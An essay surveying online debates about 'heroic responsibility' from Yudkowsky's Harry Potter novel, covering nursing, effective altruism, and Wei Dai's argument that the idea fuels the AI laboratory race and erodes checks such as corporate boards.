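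According to both Harry and the 2022 post, people shouldn't hand a problem to the authorities and stop there. In the post's DeepMind example, warning the managers was worth doing but didn't stop them.

The two standards lead to different judgments of the employee who gave the warning. Suppose the warning had a 1% chance of stopping the project but failed. The employee earns credit for that chance under the 2022 post's standard, but has failed under Harry's, as has everyone else who worked on the problem. If humanity's chance of survival is one in a thousand, people who adopt Harry's standard should expect to fail however well they work. Yudkowsky changed the goal to prevent the discouragement this causes. He also allowed himself to ease off because he had already contributed a lot, which Harry would probably call an excuse.

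People who count only their contributions may feel they have done their share and overlook an easy next step. Harry's standard gives them a reason to keep looking. People can combine the two standards by treating humanity's survival as their job when they choose what to do, and counting only their contribution when they look back. LessWrong lists Nardo's summary of the 2022 post among its articles on heroic responsibility, so at least some readers saw a connection.

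Other readers cited Harry, the novel's hero, as an argument against the post, and were told that fiction is not evidence. It isn't evidence about the odds, since an author can let a hero win however unlikely that is. A commenter in an earlier debate had made the same point by saying that Harry has "Plot Armor". The novel can still be evidence of what Yudkowsky used to recommend, and readers could fairly ask whether he had changed his mind. That evidence is limited, though, because the speech is Harry's and Yudkowsky doesn't endorse everything Harry says, as another participant in the earlier debate pointed out.

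### The debate about hospitals and schools

Yudkowsky recommended a Reddit discussion of heroic responsibility to LessWrong in August 2012. The user cousin_it objected that if many people took heroic responsibility for their own values, a handful with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Someone replied that there is no substitute for individual judgement, since even a person who obeys a code used their own judgement to choose it. That is true, but a person who chooses a code in advance is harder to mislead later, when a harmful act looks right.

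The longest debate began with an October 2014 post by the nurse Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, which drew 216 comments. She quoted the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's description of a hospital in which no one person understands a patient's whole treatment. One specialist orders a scan without knowing how it works, a technician reports a number, another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and somehow the patient improves. Alexander had learned to see himself as, at best, a "very well-functioning gear" in this machine.

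Dixon-Luinenburg had adopted heroic responsibility and expected to leave nursing, but she decided not to recommend it to her colleagues. She predicted that if average people adopted it, they would get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. In the comments she described a patient in heart failure whose doctor had good reasons to delay putting him on a ventilator. The patient suffered for five days while she hoped for an option that nobody had considered. She couldn't find one, and feeling more responsible would not have helped.

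One commenter thought the idea assumes that nobody except the hero can be trusted to do their job. The commenter preferred subsidiarity, the principle that everyone is responsible but not in the same way. The person best placed to solve a problem acts first, and others support them unless that person can't do the job. A defender answered that heroes have limited time, so they have to work out whom they can trust. For example, a nurse who feels responsible for staying alive to help her patients shouldn't grow her own wheat because she distrusts the bakery.

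The two sides wanted much the same behaviour. The critic would have advised Harry to tell McGonagall, watch what happened and do more if the bullying continued. A defender called this an excellent example of heroic responsibility, since ordinary responsibility ends once you have told her. The critic replied that advice should be judged by what people do when they hear it, and pointed out that Harry himself hadn't considered asking McGonagall for help. The critic, who had an anxiety disorder, added that people with such disorders may hear only that they should blame themselves for everything.

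The critic has the stronger argument. A careful definition can allow for delegation and limited time, but most people will learn the idea from Harry's speech, and he mentions neither there.

Yudkowsky gave the example of his partner, whose winter depression ordinary light boxes hadn't helped enough. He arranged for her to spend the winter in Chile and ordered 25 LED bulbs to build an artificial sky for her return. He doubted he would have done either without this sense of responsibility, since he had noticed that most people in the same position did neither. He added that nobody can make such an effort for everyone. The example suits the idea well because he wasn't interfering with anyone else's work and could easily stop if the lights failed.

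### Wei Dai's reassessment

In 2025, Wei Dai reconsidered heroic responsibility "in light of subsequent events". He argued that the idea, or a similar one that people had arrived at independently, was contributing to the race between laboratories to build superintelligence. In his view, each laboratory thinks or says that trying to save the world justifies its work, and together they are forcing superintelligence on humanity without its consent. He also thought the idea seemed to permit, or even oblige, Sam Altman to fight OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss him in 2023, if he believed the board was obstructing his mission.

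His argument depends on people being poor judges of themselves. If they could easily overcome their biases, it might be safe to tell them to do whatever the outcome requires. Since they can't, he would rather limit the damage with informed consent, boards and the separation of powers. Heroic responsibility weakens these checks because it requires people to override them when the job can't be done otherwise. It also makes those who do so harder to criticise, since they can claim to be acting for everyone's good.

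One commenter replied that the heads of laboratories aren't taking heroic responsibility. The commenter thought Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were seeking global power and influence, and saw that as different from taking responsibility for the world. These were personal impressions, and Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the two motives apart.

The commenter answered that responsible people stay with a problem long after others would give up, and turn down money, prestige or power they don't need to solve it. People who mainly want power change causes when the fashion changes, claim credit unfairly and work with whoever has the power they want. The commenter also thought responsible people tend to take constrained power, which is useful for only a few things. Stanislav Petrov had this kind of power as the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American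 missiles was false. A billion dollars is unconstrained power because it can buy almost anything, and it attracts people who want to manipulate its owner.

Wei Dai offered a good counterexample. Yudkowsky wrote about heroic responsibility and was also the original proponent of building a Friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. If heroic responsibility was a sound idea that its own author misapplied, Wei Dai wanted to know what had gone wrong and how others could avoid the same mistake. The commenter replied that building an AI wasn't an obvious route to power then, when it didn't seem likely to bring billions of dollars or great prestige. That may show that Yudkowsky wasn't seeking status, but it doesn't make the plan an example of constrained power, since an AI able to take over the world would give its makers more general power than any fortune.

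In another reply, a defender of heroic responsibility said the idea had always included moral limits. The defender said that people must succeed without breaking moral rules or fooling themselves, and that joining a doomed race to superintelligence was close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky taught. In a later chapter, the novel's phrase is doing the right thing "no matter the cost to yourself", which is different from doing it no matter the harm to others. On Altman, the defender thought that any founder would normally resist being fired, and that both sides should use only lawful and ethical means.

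Yudkowsky's wider work, including the 2022 post's rejection of unethical acts, supports this reading. But the passage in chapter 75 doesn't state the limits. It says that following the rules is no excuse and that "you've got to get the job done no matter what". A reader who knows only that passage could easily conclude that a board's decision is one more rule to get around.

A third commenter suggested keeping the idea but adding a rule against acts that some notable group would consider very harmful. Wei Dai thought this was untried and risky compared with existing institutions, but the commenter doubted that those institutions made much difference to AI.

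Wei Dai's claim about the cause of the race is hard to test. Companies would have had strong commercial reasons to compete even if nobody had written about heroic responsibility, and one of his critics doubted that the leaders of large laboratories would say it motivated them. His point about institutions doesn't depend on what caused the race. A board can restrain a chief executive only if the executive accepts its decisions even when they seem wrong, and people who feel personally responsible for humanity's survival will find that especially hard. This criticism applies less to MIRI's current strategy, which asks governments to stop the race and doesn't ask any individual to override them.

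*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (Dumbledore's Army, 2025) adds that villains take heroic responsibility too. Martin Luther King could have decided that leading a national movement wasn't a local minister's job, and Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his. The essay advises people to ask whether a goal is right before cheering for someone determined to achieve it. Onlookers can use this advice more easily than the person pursuing the goal, who is usually already sure it is right.

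### A hundred people and one problem

A similar argument followed a talk to organisers of university effective altruism groups. The speaker, who posts as kuhanj, wanted the movement to recover its ambition after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Kuhanj condemned FTX's reckless and unethical conduct but thought the movement now had too little urgency for the problems it cared about.

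A commenter who often felt heroic responsibility still didn't want to encourage it. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they finish it, but if each tries to solve all of it, they may manage only 0.01% each, or 1% in total. The commenter also expected many of them to make the problem worse.

These figures illustrate the worry but don't show how often it comes true. The first group also succeeds only if its members divide the work without leaving gaps, which matters a great deal if a partial solution is worth nothing, as Furcas argued about alignment in 2013. If survival requires all 100 parts, and each person independently has a 99% chance of finishing theirs, the chance that every part gets finished is only about 37%. If a few others take responsibility for the whole and repair nine out of ten gaps, that chance rises to about 90%. The example is therefore a good argument against everyone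 trying to do everything, but a group still needs someone to check for gaps.

The commenter listed other ways heroic responsibility goes wrong. People leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything. They cut corners that turn out to matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. They also talk themselves into bets by saying even a 1% chance would be worth it, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. People with good enough judgement would avoid all these mistakes, but the commenter thought most people's judgement was too poor to rely on.

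The speaker replied that taking too little responsibility has probably done far more harm than taking too much. Most of that harm is hard to see because it comes from inaction, such as billionaires doing less than they could about poverty or AI risk. The speaker had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything. The speaker also thought conventional wisdom does damage by letting well-off people avoid asking how much they should give or whether they should eat meat.

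The speaker thought the disagreement depended on how well things will go by default and how easy it is to do good rather than harm. Someone who expects doom has more reason to want bold action. But the difficulty of doing good matters just as much in AI, where people who try to make the technology safe may end up speeding it up.

The commenter then agreed that the wider world should take more responsibility, and had meant the warning only for effective altruists. The speaker accepted that heroic responsibility can be risky for people who already centre their careers on doing good, but thought most people who call themselves effective altruists don't. Whether the advice is right therefore depends on the audience. Readers of the 2022 post probably include many who already feel too responsible, since people who don't care about a danger rarely read long essays about it.

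### Signs of too much and too little

Participants in these debates described several signs that a person is taking too much responsibility. One is anxiously trying to take on every problem at once, which leads to exhaustion. Another is acting as if nobody else could take responsibility, without finding out who is already working on the problem. A programmer gave the example of new colleagues who insist on changing the programming language or adding tests, without noticing the tests that already exist.

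You have also taken on too much responsibility when someone else can use it to control you. One commenter found the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship with someone who threatened suicide and blamed the commenter for not helping enough. The commenter was able to leave only by deciding that the friend was responsible for their own life, and noted that staying hadn't been helping the friend either.

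A reader of *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* observed that people who take too little responsibility often agree that something should be done but expect somebody else to do it. Others pass a problem to the next department, or stop once they have reported it to their superiors. The critic who preferred subsidiarity eventually accepted that this can be a serious failure, citing a man who saw a colleague abusing a child, reported it, and did nothing more when nothing significant came of the report. The critic thought the man needed a better sense of when the system might fail, more than a stronger sense of duty, because organisations rarely act against their own respected members.
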